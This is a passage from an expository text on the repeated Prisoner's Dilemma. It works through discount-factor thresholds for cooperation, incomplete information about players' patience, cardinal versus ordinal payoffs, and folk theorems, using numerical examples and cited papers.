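Cooperating for a while and defecting later doesn't help her either. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, she faces the same choice and the same future as at the start, so defecting in round 11 is worthwhile only if it was worthwhile in round 1.

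The threat also has to be credible. Schaefer (2023) checks this in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* with a two-by-two table, because in every history either nobody has defected yet or somebody has. With the payoffs used here, Tanya's average payoff per round (her present value multiplied by 1 − δ) is as follows.

| | Cinque plays grim trigger | Cinque always defects |
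|---|---|---|
| Tanya plays grim trigger | 3 | δ |
| Tanya always defects | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

The right-hand column covers play after a defection, where defecting is always the best reply because δ is below 1. The left-hand column covers play before any defection, where cooperating is a best reply if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which again means δ ≥ 0.5. So grim trigger is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 0.5. The four numbers in the table form another Prisoner's Dilemma when δ is below 0.5 and a stag hunt, in which each player wants to match the other's action, when δ is above 0.5.

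No other strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower discount factor than grim trigger requires. Tanya can guarantee herself at least 1 a round by always defecting, whatever Cinque does, so he cannot punish her more harshly than grim trigger does. At δ = 0.4, therefore, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

This matters to researchers who train computer programs on repeated games, because they choose the discount factor themselves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) says that people routinely overlook that this setting determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. With these payoffs, there is no equilibrium at δ = 0.4 in which both programs always cooperate, so two programs that learn to defect haven't failed to find one.

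The derivation assumes that players lose nothing by using a complicated strategy instead of a simple one. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) treats strategies as machines and deducts from a player's payoff for each internal state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If both players use it, neither ever enters the punishing state, so Tanya can raise her payoff by dropping that state and cooperating unconditionally. But then Cinque can exploit her, so both playing grim trigger is not an equilibrium for any positive deduction.

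The paper's remedy is to move the punishment to the start of the game. Both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate, and any departure from the pattern sends them back to the beginning. For example, two opening rounds of defection require three states. If the players care about their long-run average payoff, a player who follows this pattern gets 3. One who always defects needs only one state and gets 1, 1 and 5 repeatedly, an average of 7/3. Following the pattern earns 2/3 more but uses two more states, so it is worthwhile if each state reduces the payoff by no more than 1/3. By the paper's formula, no other number of opening rounds can support cooperation with these payoffs if the reduction per state is larger.

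### The threshold for tit for tat

Now suppose Cinque plays tit for tat. If Tanya defects forever, she gets 5 once and 1 thereafter, as she would against grim trigger. But Cinque now cooperates again the round after she does, so she can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. She then gets 5 in each round she defects and 0 in each round she cooperates, because he is retaliating for her last defection.

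She needs to consider only these two deviations. Cinque's next move depends only on her last move, so she needs just two rules, one for when he is about to cooperate and one for when he is about to defect. If she cooperates when he is about to cooperate, they cooperate forever. If she defects, she can respond to his retaliation by defecting again, which leads to permanent defection, or by cooperating, which leads to alternation.

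Alternating gives her T + δS every two rounds, so its present value is (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), multiplying both sides by it gives R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Here that is 2/3. Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium with itself only if δ meets both this condition and the earlier one, so the threshold is the higher of the two minimum values.

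| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.7 | 10.00 | 7.33 | 9.80 |

At δ = 0.6, Tanya should cooperate with a grim-trigger player but alternate between defecting and cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. If she defects once against tit for tat, she gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, after which mutual cooperation can resume. That loss outweighs the gain only if she is fairly patient. Against grim trigger, she loses less per round, but the loss recurs in every later round.

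The gap between the thresholds depends on the payoffs. It disappears if T + S is no greater than R + P, because any discount factor high enough to deter permanent defection then also deters alternating. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, use a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5 and find a threshold of 1/3 for both strategies. In an example from *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a Northwestern University course handout, both thresholds are 1/2. Readers who know only examples like these could easily conclude that a forgiving strategy never needs a higher discount factor than an unforgiving one.

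Another problem with tit for tat is that a player patient enough to be deterred by it is usually too patient to carry it out. Suppose both players use it and Tanya defects once by mistake. Cinque can retaliate, which starts the alternation and is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to him, or ignore the mistake, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Tanya compared the same two amounts when deciding whether to alternate, so he, like her, prefers steady cooperation if δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 26.3 and forgiving is worth 30.

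That leaves δ = 2/3, where Cinque is indifferent. But tit for tat also requires both players to keep defecting after both have defected. At δ = 2/3, continued defection is worth 3 to Tanya. If she cooperates once instead, she gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 6. So with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat isn't subgame perfect at any discount factor. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* mentions a single "knife-edge" value at which it is. Such a value exists only if T + S equals R + P, as it does in Maor and Solan's game, where the value is 1/3.

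### What patience permits

Tanya's best reply to permanent defection is to defect, however patient she is. Mutual permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor. It is also subgame perfect, because defecting remains the best reply after any history.

Above the threshold, a cooperative equilibrium exists alongside this one. Tanya's best strategy still depends on Cinque's, as her payoffs at δ = 0.9 show.

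| Cinque's strategy | Tanya always cooperates | Tanya always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 |

No strategy is best against all four, because she must start by defecting to do best against always-defect, but if she starts that way against grim trigger, she earns less than half of what she could have.

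If she is impatient enough that δ is below 0.2, the one-round argument still holds under repetition, and always defecting is her best reply to every possible opponent. Cooperating lowers her payoff in the current round by at least 1. In return, she can get at most 5 in every later round, instead of the 1 she can guarantee herself by defecting, so her future gain is at most 4δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 in this range.

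Above 0.2 this is no longer true, although the opponent who makes the difference may be a strange one. Imagine that Cinque defects in round 1, then cooperates forever if Tanya cooperated in that round and defects forever if she didn't. At δ = 0.3, she gets 2.14 by cooperating once and exploiting him from then on, and 1.43 by always defecting. So between 0.2 and 0.5, always defecting isn't required against everyone, but the players still can't sustain cooperation in every round. From 0.5 upwards they can, though nothing forces them to. (These boundaries depend on the gaps between the payoffs, so they can move even if the ranking stays the same.)

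When the discount factor meets the threshold, cooperation can be stable, but so can mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that people are more courteous in villages than in big cities because they are more likely to meet again. A high chance of meeting again does explain how villagers can keep courtesy going, but mutual rudeness would be just as stable. To explain why a particular village is polite, we also need to know how its residents came to expect politeness from each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the same point about learning programs, arguing that saying they "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game conveys almost nothing about what they do.

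### When players don't know how patient the other is

If Tanya and Cinque have different discount factors and each knows the other's, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if both factors are at or above the threshold. If Tanya has δ = 0.9 but Cinque has δ = 0.4, he will defect, and she will defect because she knows he will.

Maor and Solan studied what happens if each player knows only their own discount factor. They assumed that each player either plays grim trigger or always defects, depending on how patient they are and what they believe about the other. Let q again be the probability Tanya assigns to Cinque playing grim trigger. At δ = 0.9 it had to be above 1/17 for her to play it too, and the cutoff at other discount factors depends on what she stands to gain and lose:

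- If Cinque plays grim trigger, she gets 3/(1 − δ) instead of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), a gain of (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).
- If Cinque always defects, she gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the same as before afterwards, a loss of 1.

She should therefore play grim trigger if q(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) is at least 1 − q, which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

for δ of at least 0.5.

| Tanya's δ | How sure she must be that Cinque will cooperate |
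|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At a discount factor of exactly 0.5, a player gains nothing by cooperating with a cooperator, so she can't accept any risk that the other player will defect. As she becomes more patient, the possible gain grows while the possible loss stays at 1, so she can reasonably cooperate on weaker evidence. The threshold of 0.5 therefore applies to a player who is certain that the other is a cooperator.

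q depends on Cinque's beliefs about Tanya as well as on his patience. He could have δ = 0.6 and still defect because he thinks Tanya is probably impatient. So she has to consider how patient he is, how patient he thinks she is, how patient he thinks she thinks he is, and so on without end.

Maor and Solan proved that this endless list reduces to three conditions. Players cooperate only if their own discount factor is at or above the threshold. Players who cooperate must believe the other player is likely enough to cooperate, by the standard in the table. Players who defect must not believe the other player is so likely to cooperate that they would do better by cooperating themselves.

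Maor (2010), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the full proof, checking each way a player might deviate. One is to cooperate in round 1 to see what the other player does, then defect if they cooperated. Against a grim-trigger player, this changes Tanya's payoff by 4δ − 2 compared with defecting from the start. She loses if δ is below 0.5 and gains if it is above 0.5, but in the latter case she would gain more by continuing to cooperate. Waiting longer before defecting doesn't help either, because she learns nothing more about Cinque after round 1.

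These conditions can hold in more than one way. In an example adapted from Maor and Solan, each player's discount factor is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability and independently of the other's. In one equilibrium, everyone with 0.6 or 0.9 cooperates. A player with 0.6 then has a 2/3 chance of meeting a cooperator, more than the 50 percent they need. In another equilibrium, only players with 0.9 cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then 1/3, which is too low for a player with 0.6 but high enough for a player with 0.9. As usual, there is also an equilibrium in which everybody defects. A player with 0.6 should cooperate in the first equilibrium and defect in the second, even though their patience and their information about the other player's patience are the same in both.

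More accurate information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that each player knows the other's discount factor to within 0.01 and considers every value in that range equally likely. If Tanya's discount factor is 0.505, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Cinque's is below 0.5, in which case he will defect. She needs to be 96 percent sure that he will cooperate, so she defects. Slightly more patient players know they may be facing someone like Tanya, so they defect too, and this gives players who are a little more patient than them a reason to defect.

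The process stops only at 0.6. A player at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it, and 0.6 is the point at which even odds are enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Two players who both have δ = 0.55 will therefore defect, although each knows that the other is above 0.5. Tanya thinks Cinque might be at 0.54, in which case he might think she is at 0.53, and so on down to someone who really would defect. Reducing the margin of error from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the chain longer but leaves the cutoff at 0.6. In Maor and Solan's version, with T = 4, the cutoff rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

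The players do much better if their near-certainty extends to each other's beliefs. Suppose that in almost every situation, each is almost certain of both discount factors, almost certain that the other is almost certain, and so on. Maor and Solan show that the players can then cooperate in nearly every situation where they could cooperate with full information, and that neither can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

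Players who don't trust each other enough to cooperate at the start may still be able to cooperate later. Suppose that Tanya has δ = 0.6 and Cinque knows it, but she thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that his is also 0.6 and a 60 percent chance that it is 0.2. She won't cooperate in round 1, because she would need the chance that his is 0.6 to be 50 percent. Another of Maor and Solan's examples, again adapted to these payoffs, suggests how the two could still cooperate later. Tanya defects in round 1. If Cinque cooperates in that round, both play grim trigger from round 2 on, ignoring what happened in round 1. If he defects, both defect forever.

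If Cinque is patient, cooperating in round 1 gets him 0 now and 3 in every later round, worth 4.5 in total, compared with 2.5 for defecting. If he is impatient, he could pretend to be patient and then exploit Tanya in round 2, but that is worth 1.05, less than the 1.25 he gets by defecting from the start. So only a patient Cinque is willing to give up a point in the first round, and if he does, Tanya can safely cooperate from the second.

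## Why a ranking of outcomes cannot settle the repeated game

In a single round, Tanya needed only the order of the four payoffs to work out that she should defect. Suppose she again knows only the order, T > R > P > S, but will play repeatedly against someone who uses grim trigger. If she always cooperates, she gets R in every round. If she always defects, she gets T once and then P forever. Defecting therefore gains her T − R in round 1 and loses her R − P in every later round. She cannot work out whether the gain outweighs the losses, because the ranking does not include their sizes.

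A ranking of single outcomes does settle some comparisons between sequences. If one sequence is at least as good as another in every round and better in some, Tanya should prefer it, provided that what she wants in one round doesn't depend on what happens in the others. But her ranking gives her only a partial order over sequences, so even though she can compare T with R, she can't compare every pair of sequences that contain them.

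| Cinque's strategy | Tanya always cooperates | Tanya always defects | Better sequence, from the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | S, S, S… | P, P, P… | Defecting |
| Always cooperate | R, R, R… | T, T, T… | Defecting |
| Grim trigger | R, R, R… | T, P, P… | Undecided |
| Tit for tat | R, R, R… | T, P, P… | Undecided |

The top row shows that permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, whatever the numbers are. But whether grim trigger is also an equilibrium depends on the comparison that the ranking does not settle. Some players can make that comparison without numbers. A player who cares only about the current round will defect, because T is better than R. If only the long-run average matters to a player, they will cooperate, because a single round doesn't affect the average and R is better than P in all later rounds.

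### How far the numbers move the threshold

For a player who adds up discounted payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is a ratio of two differences between payoffs, and applying an increasing function to the payoffs can change the ratio without changing their order. The table shows how the threshold changes when we replace the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with their square roots or their squares.

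| | T, R, P, S | Grim-trigger threshold | Tit-for-tat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 2.24, 1.73, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Original payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Squares | 25, 9, 1, 0 | 0.67 | None |

Three players each have δ = 0.6 and rank the outcomes in the same way. The player with the square-root payoffs should cooperate with grim trigger and tit for tat. The player with the original payoffs should cooperate with grim trigger but alternate against tit for tat. The player with the squared payoffs shouldn't keep cooperating with either.

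The payoffs can be chosen to give any threshold t between 0 and 1. If T, P and S stay at 5, 1 and 0, setting R = 5 − 4t keeps R between P and T and makes the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) = 4t/4 = t. If R is 4.96, the threshold is 0.01, and almost anyone should cooperate with a grim-trigger player. If R is 1.04, the threshold is 0.99, and even a player with δ = 0.98 should defect.

Changing only the zero and the unit of the payoffs doesn't change the threshold. If we multiply every payoff by a positive number a and then add b, the b cancels out of each gap and the a cancels out of the ratio. Payoffs of 57, 37, 17 and 7 still give a threshold of 20/40, or 0.5.

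In the case of Bill and Rose's caps, the extra information is how much more each player values the other's cap. Suppose they get new caps every week and face the same choice each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each player's own cap a value of V and the other's cap a value of kV, where k is above 1, and adds the values when someone ends up with both. That makes T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0, so the grim-trigger threshold is V/kV, or 1/k. We know from the ranking only that each prefers the other's cap. If they like it twice as much as their own, they need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep swapping, and if they like it only 10 percent more, they need at least about 0.91.

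Tanya may not need exact figures, though. Chambers and Echenique, in *On multiple discount rates*, consider a person who chooses one stream over another only if it has the higher discounted value at every discount factor in some set. With the original payoffs, if Tanya knows only that her δ is between 0.6 and 0.9, she can decide to cooperate with a grim-trigger player, but she can't decide if the range is 0.4 to 0.6. She may not need exact payoffs either. If she knows that R is at least halfway from P to T, she knows that the threshold is at most 0.5.

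### Taking turns at exploiting each other

The squared payoffs also break the condition 2R > T + S, since 18 is less than 25. If Tanya and Cinque take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each averages 12.5 a round, compared with 9 for mutual cooperation. Discounting favours whoever defects first, but the other player can still do better than under mutual cooperation. At δ = 2/3, mutual cooperation is worth 27 to each of them, while taking turns is worth 45 to the player who defects first and 30 to the player who defects second.

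*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin 2013) explains the condition by comparing R with an equal split of the T and S that the players receive when only one defects. This adds one player's payoff to the other's, which is awkward if the payoffs are utilities. We can avoid this by having the players take turns defecting, so that each gets both T and S, in different rounds, and compares the average with their own R.

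The condition also determines whether tit for tat can sustain cooperation. Tit for tat deters an opponent from alternating between defection and cooperation only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is below 1 exactly when 2R is greater than T + S. With the squared payoffs, this minimum is 16/9, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Even in a single round, mutual cooperation is less appealing without the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both players may then do better by randomising independently. With the squared payoffs, if each cooperates with probability 0.8, each can expect 0.64 × 9 + 0.16 × 25 + 0.04 × 1 = 9.8, which is more than the 9 from mutual cooperation. So calling mutual cooperation the best that two equal players can do already relies on cardinal payoffs.

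### When it makes sense to add payoffs

Tanya also needs a rule for combining the numbers. The usual rule is to multiply each payoff by a power of δ and add up the results, but she could instead judge a sequence by its worst round, or dislike sequences that fluctuate.

The standard defence of the rule starts from a ranking of whole sequences. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions on such a ranking imply impatience, at least for broad classes of sequences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical faults in the argument and isolated the two conditions that do most of the work:

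- *Initial-tradeoff independence.* What happens from round 3 onwards doesn't affect how a person trades off rounds 1 and 2. If Tanya prefers T then P to R then R when mutual defection follows both, she must still prefer it when mutual cooperation follows both.
- *Stationarity.* If two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else up by one round doesn't change which sequence she prefers.

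Stationarity carries the independence of rounds 1 and 2 over to rounds 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on, so Tanya's preferences about any set of rounds are independent of what happens in the others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this property *strong separability* in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if a ranking is complete and transitive and covers at least three components, strong separability is essentially what allows us to represent it as a sum of one number per component.

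Each round could still have its own set of numbers, but stationarity requires the numbers for rounds 2, 3 and 4 to produce the same preferences as those for rounds 1, 2 and 3. Additive numbers are unique apart from their zero and unit, so each round's numbers must be the previous round's multiplied by a constant, δ. A further condition, that the very distant future has little influence on preferences, keeps δ below 1.

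Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that δ is then unique and that the payoffs are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem assumes that outcomes can vary continuously, as amounts of money roughly do. So a complete ranking of sequences, unlike a ranking of single outcomes, can settle the repeated game, because we can recover δ and the payoffs from it.

Suppose Tanya is indifferent between two sequences, T for three rounds and then P forever, or P for three rounds and then T forever. The first three rounds must then carry the same total weight as all the later ones. The first three carry a share of 1 − δ³, so δ³ = 1/2 and δ is about 0.79. Suppose she is also indifferent between R forever and T for three rounds followed by P forever. R must then be halfway between T and P, so if we set T to 5 and P to 1, R is 3. Her threshold is therefore 0.5, and we can conclude without asking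 her about money or gambles that she is patient enough to cooperate with a grim-trigger player.

In 1982, Fishburn and Rubinstein derived constant discounting from a simpler kind of ranking, which compares single outcomes received at particular times, such as $3 in round 1 and $5 in round 3. *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* notes that their derivation also relies on stationarity.

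These conditions may not hold. Schwarz's textbook gives the example of someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day. Whether they want wine on Tuesday depends on what they drink on Monday and Wednesday, so their preferences aren't separable. Tanya's preferences could easily be non-separable too. Being exploited after fifty rounds of mutual cooperation might hurt her much more than being exploited by a stranger in round 1.

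The textbook suggests describing the outcomes more fully, so that "wine after a day without wine" and "wine after a day with wine" become different items. We could likewise distinguish Tanya's betrayal by a stranger from her betrayal by an old partner. This may restore separability, but her payoffs would then depend on the history of play, so she and Cinque would no longer be repeating the same game. The economist Asen Kochov notes that more and more empirical findings are hard to fit to the standard model, which assumes additive separability over time.

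Stationarity has attracted more criticism. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans' model, and psychologists have long reported that people tend to violate it. One common alternative, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968, gives the current round full weight and reduces the weight of all later rounds by an extra factor. Suppose Tanya's δ is 0.6 but she counts every later round at 60 percent of its usual weight. Her weights are then 1, 0.36, 0.216 and so on. When she is about to play a grim-trigger opponent, defecting gains her 2 now and costs her 2 in every later round, a total loss she values at only 1.8, so she defects. The night before, when all the rounds are still in the future, she values the gain from defecting in the first round at 0.72 and the loss at 1.08, so she hopes she will cooperate.

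This makes it harder to say what is rational for Tanya, because she is above the threshold one day and below it the next. Many people regard such reversals as irrational, and this is the usual argument for stationarity. But the philosopher Craig Callender argues that discounting at a changing rate is often rational, and a changing rate doesn't always lead to reversals. Suppose Tanya is perfectly patient but thinks the continuation probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The chance of reaching round 2 is 0.6, the chance of reaching round 3 is 0.45 and the chance of reaching round 4 is 0.378. The ratio of each chance to the one before it rises, because a game that has lasted a while probably has the higher continuation probability. Tanya will still agree with these weights when she reaches the later rounds, but no single δ describes them.

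### Dollars in each round and dollars in total

Suppose now that 5, 3, 1 and 0 are dollars, and that extra dollars matter less to Tanya the more she has. She might take the square root of each round's dollars and then add up the results, or she might add up the dollars and then take the square root of the total.

Taking the square root of each round's payoff suits someone who has to spend the money as it arrives, perhaps on meals that won't keep. For this person, the gap between T and R shrinks relative to the gap between T and P, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.41. Square roots suit savers less well. Pavlo Blavatskyy points out that a person with this kind of utility function generally prefers a million dollars today plus a million tomorrow to two million today. With square roots, this happens whenever δ is above about 0.41. But someone who received two million today could save half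 of it until tomorrow, so Blavatskyy proposes a model in which splitting and delaying a payment never makes it more attractive.

If Tanya cares only about the discounted total and is certain to receive the payments, taking the square root of that total doesn't change her choice. The larger total also has the larger square root, so the threshold stays at 0.5, as it would with any other increasing function of the total.

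But it does make a difference if the game ends at random. Let the continuation probability be 0.5, and suppose that Tanya has no other money and doesn't discount. Against grim trigger, always cooperating and always defecting both earn $6 on average. Cooperating is the bigger gamble, because it pays $3 if the game stops after one round and $30 if it lasts ten, compared with $5 and $14 for defecting. Tanya dislikes the extra risk, so she prefers to defect. The continuation probability has to reach about 0.57 before always cooperating becomes the better of these two plans. The same square root therefore lowers the threshold when we apply it to each round and raises it when we apply it to the total. (If the game multiplies Tanya's wealth instead of adding to it, the logarithm of her wealth becomes important.)

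An experimenter can therefore measure someone's utilities correctly for a single round and still be wrong to add them across rounds. If Tanya cares about the square root of her total, then in a one-round game she would accept about $2.62 for certain in place of an even chance of $5 or $1. From gambles like this, the experimenter would assign her utilities of √5, √3, 1 and 0, add them across rounds, and calculate a threshold of 0.41. Her actual threshold is 0.5 for payments she is certain to receive.

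### Whether each round is really a Prisoner's Dilemma

Schwarz, in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, thinks it is a mistake to call the payoffs of each round "utilities". If they are utilities, they already take account of everything Tanya cares about, and she ought to defect in every round. She doesn't need backward induction or any belief about what Cinque will do later to see this, because defecting dominates.

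In Schwarz's example, mutual cooperation pays $10 each, mutual defection pays $5 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator nothing. Over 100 rounds against tit for tat, someone who cooperates until the last round and then defects makes $1,005, while someone who always defects makes $510. A player who wants as much money as possible should therefore cooperate at first. Schwarz argues that defecting then doesn't have the higher utility in those early rounds, so they aren't true Prisoner's Dilemmas. The payoffs must stand for something other than utility, such as money, that the players have decided to add up.

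Akin's account of utility seems to lead to the same conclusion. He takes payoffs to measure how desirable an outcome is, counting all its consequences. In a letter to Inference (2021), he imagines a prisoner who betrays a partner, walks free, and is shot a week later by the partner's cousin. Anyone who expects this will find betrayal much less attractive, and the game is "no longer really a prisoner's dilemma". If the cousin's revenge reduces the value of T, Cinque's retaliation in the next round would seem to reduce it too.

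The best reply uses a distinction from Schwarz's own textbook between the utility of a fact and its *subvalue*. You might be sorry to learn that you are going to rent a very large flat, because it will probably be expensive or far from the centre. The size could still add to the flat's overall utility if we hold the price and location fixed, and this contribution is its subvalue.

We can likewise treat a round's payoffs as components of the utility of the whole sequence. T = 5 and R = 3 then mean that if we hold every other round fixed, a sequence is better with T in this round than with R. Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma in its components. But Tanya's move changes the later rounds, because Cinque responds to it. At δ = 0.9, defecting against grim trigger gives her 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but 14 instead of 30 over the whole sequence. The later payoffs already include Cinque's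 retaliation, so subtracting it from T would count it twice. The cousin's revenge happens outside the game, so T is the only place to count it.

An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks whether someone who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner is choosing a dominated act. One reply is that she isn't. A dominance argument has to hold fixed whatever her choice can't affect. In repeated play that is her partner's strategy, though the moves it produces can change with hers. Defecting is better against some strategies and worse against others, so it doesn't dominate cooperating.

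Schwarz and a defender of this reply can agree about what Tanya should do but disagree about what it means to call cooperation rational. Schwarz holds that it is never rational to cooperate in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or not, and that repeated play for money is a different problem, in which cooperating can be the best way to get what one wants. If the payoffs are components, it can be rational to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as part of a plan for the whole sequence, even though a player gives up something in each round in which they cooperate.

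The component view gives the standard calculations a clear meaning only if values are separable across rounds. If the value Tanya places on T in this round depends on what happened in the last ten, she has no fixed set of numbers to add up. She can still choose between cooperating and defecting, but she has to compare whole sequences directly, and a threshold calculated from four payoffs won't help her.

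## Folk theorems and the outcomes patient players can sustain

If Tanya and Cinque can each add up payoffs across rounds and their discount factors are close to 1, they have many equilibria besides grim trigger and permanent defection, with different payoffs. Results that describe the whole range of these payoffs are called *folk theorems* because game theorists in the 1950s knew the original one before anyone published it.

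### The payoffs that are possible

A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by mixing the four outcomes of a round in some proportion. For example, if both cooperate in half the rounds and Tanya exploits Cinque in the other half, she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. On a graph with her average on one axis and his on the other, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5).

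Some of these pairs can't come from an equilibrium, because Tanya won't accept less than the 1 a round she can guarantee herself by always defecting. This is also her *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold her to when she responds as well as possible. A pair of payoffs is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

This condition cuts two tips off the figure and leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, draws the same region for the same four payoffs. At (4.33, 1), both players cooperate in a third of the rounds and Tanya exploits Cinque in the rest. That is the most she can average if he gets no less than he could guarantee himself.

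### What the theorems say

According to the original folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium. The players follow a pattern of moves that produces these payoffs. If one departs from the pattern, the other holds that player to the minimax payoff forever. In some games this threat isn't credible, because carrying it out hurts the punisher too much.

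Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, proved a subgame-perfect version of the folk theorem for players who don't discount at all. In their proofs, punishments last only long enough to wipe out the offender's gain. A player who refuses to punish is punished in turn, and so is anyone who refuses to carry out that second punishment. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, carrying out a punishment of any fixed length doesn't make the punisher worse off.

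Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, allowed for discounting and used a simpler threat. Patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both of them more than some equilibrium of the one-round game, if they agree to play that equilibrium forever after a deviation. Friedman discussed only Nash equilibrium, but the strategies are also subgame perfect, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

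Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem covers payoffs that Friedman's leaves out. In one of their examples, two players each choose C or D. They get 1 each if both choose C and −1 each if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Choosing C is always better in a single round, so the one-round equilibrium gives each player 1. Neither player can get more than that, so Friedman's theorem adds nothing. But the minimax payoff is 0, so under Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem patient players could also average between 0 and 1.

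A player who punishes by choosing D loses 2 a round, while the victim gets 0. The punisher will do this only under threat of a longer punishment, which somebody else must be willing to carry out under threat of a still longer one. With discounting, making a punishment longer eventually adds almost nothing to it, so the threats eventually fail to deter. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players choose D for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and then return to the original pattern. Anyone who stops punishing early restarts the punishment and so delays the return.

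This works in every two-player game. With three or more players, there may be no way to reward those who punish without also rewarding the offender, so the theorem needs a further condition that rules out such cases.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the one-round equilibrium gives each player the minimax payoff of 1. Permanent mutual defection is therefore both the harshest possible punishment and a credible one. Friedman's theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than 1, so the more elaborate punishments aren't needed.

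### Proving Friedman's version

Suppose a repeating pattern of moves gives Tanya an average of v, where v is more than 1. If δ is close to 1, her discounted average from any point in the pattern onwards is close to v, because it hardly matters which part of the cycle comes first. If she deviates, she gets at most 5 now and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of

(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ.

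This falls towards 1 as δ rises towards 1. Since v is more than 1, following the pattern is better once δ is high enough. The same argument applies to Cinque. Permanent defection is a credible threat, so the strategies are subgame perfect. (If no short pattern gives exactly the right proportions, the players can come close with a long one, or let a lottery that both can see choose their moves.)

How patient the players must be depends on the pattern. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each pattern is an equilibrium, assuming that any deviation leads to permanent defection.

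| Repeating pattern | Average per round (Tanya, Cinque) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.50 |
| Tanya exploits Cinque, then he exploits her | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both cooperate, then both defect | 2, 2 | 0.71 |
| Both cooperate, then Tanya exploits Cinque | 4, 1.5 | 0.84 |

Cooperating only half the time gives players lower payoffs than steady cooperation but requires more patience. A player who cheats in a cooperative round still gains 2, but loses 2 only in every second round afterwards. In the last row, Tanya would keep to the pattern at any δ above 0.37. Cinque needs a higher δ, because he still gains as much by cheating in a cooperative round and has much less to lose.

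The order of moves also matters. Suppose Tanya exploits Cinque in round 1 and they cooperate in every later round. At δ = 0.5, their discounted averages are again 4 and 1.5, but this plan is an equilibrium. Cinque accepts being exploited in round 1 because all his rewards are still to come.

### Cooperation below the usual threshold

Taking turns at exploiting each other needs much less patience than steady cooperation. The player whose turn it is to defect gets 5 and has no reason to deviate. The other gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, 0 in the one after, and so on. That player could defect instead and get 1 forever, so keeping to the pattern is at least as good when

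(S + δT)/(1 − δ²) ≥ P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives S + δT ≥ P + δP, so

δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

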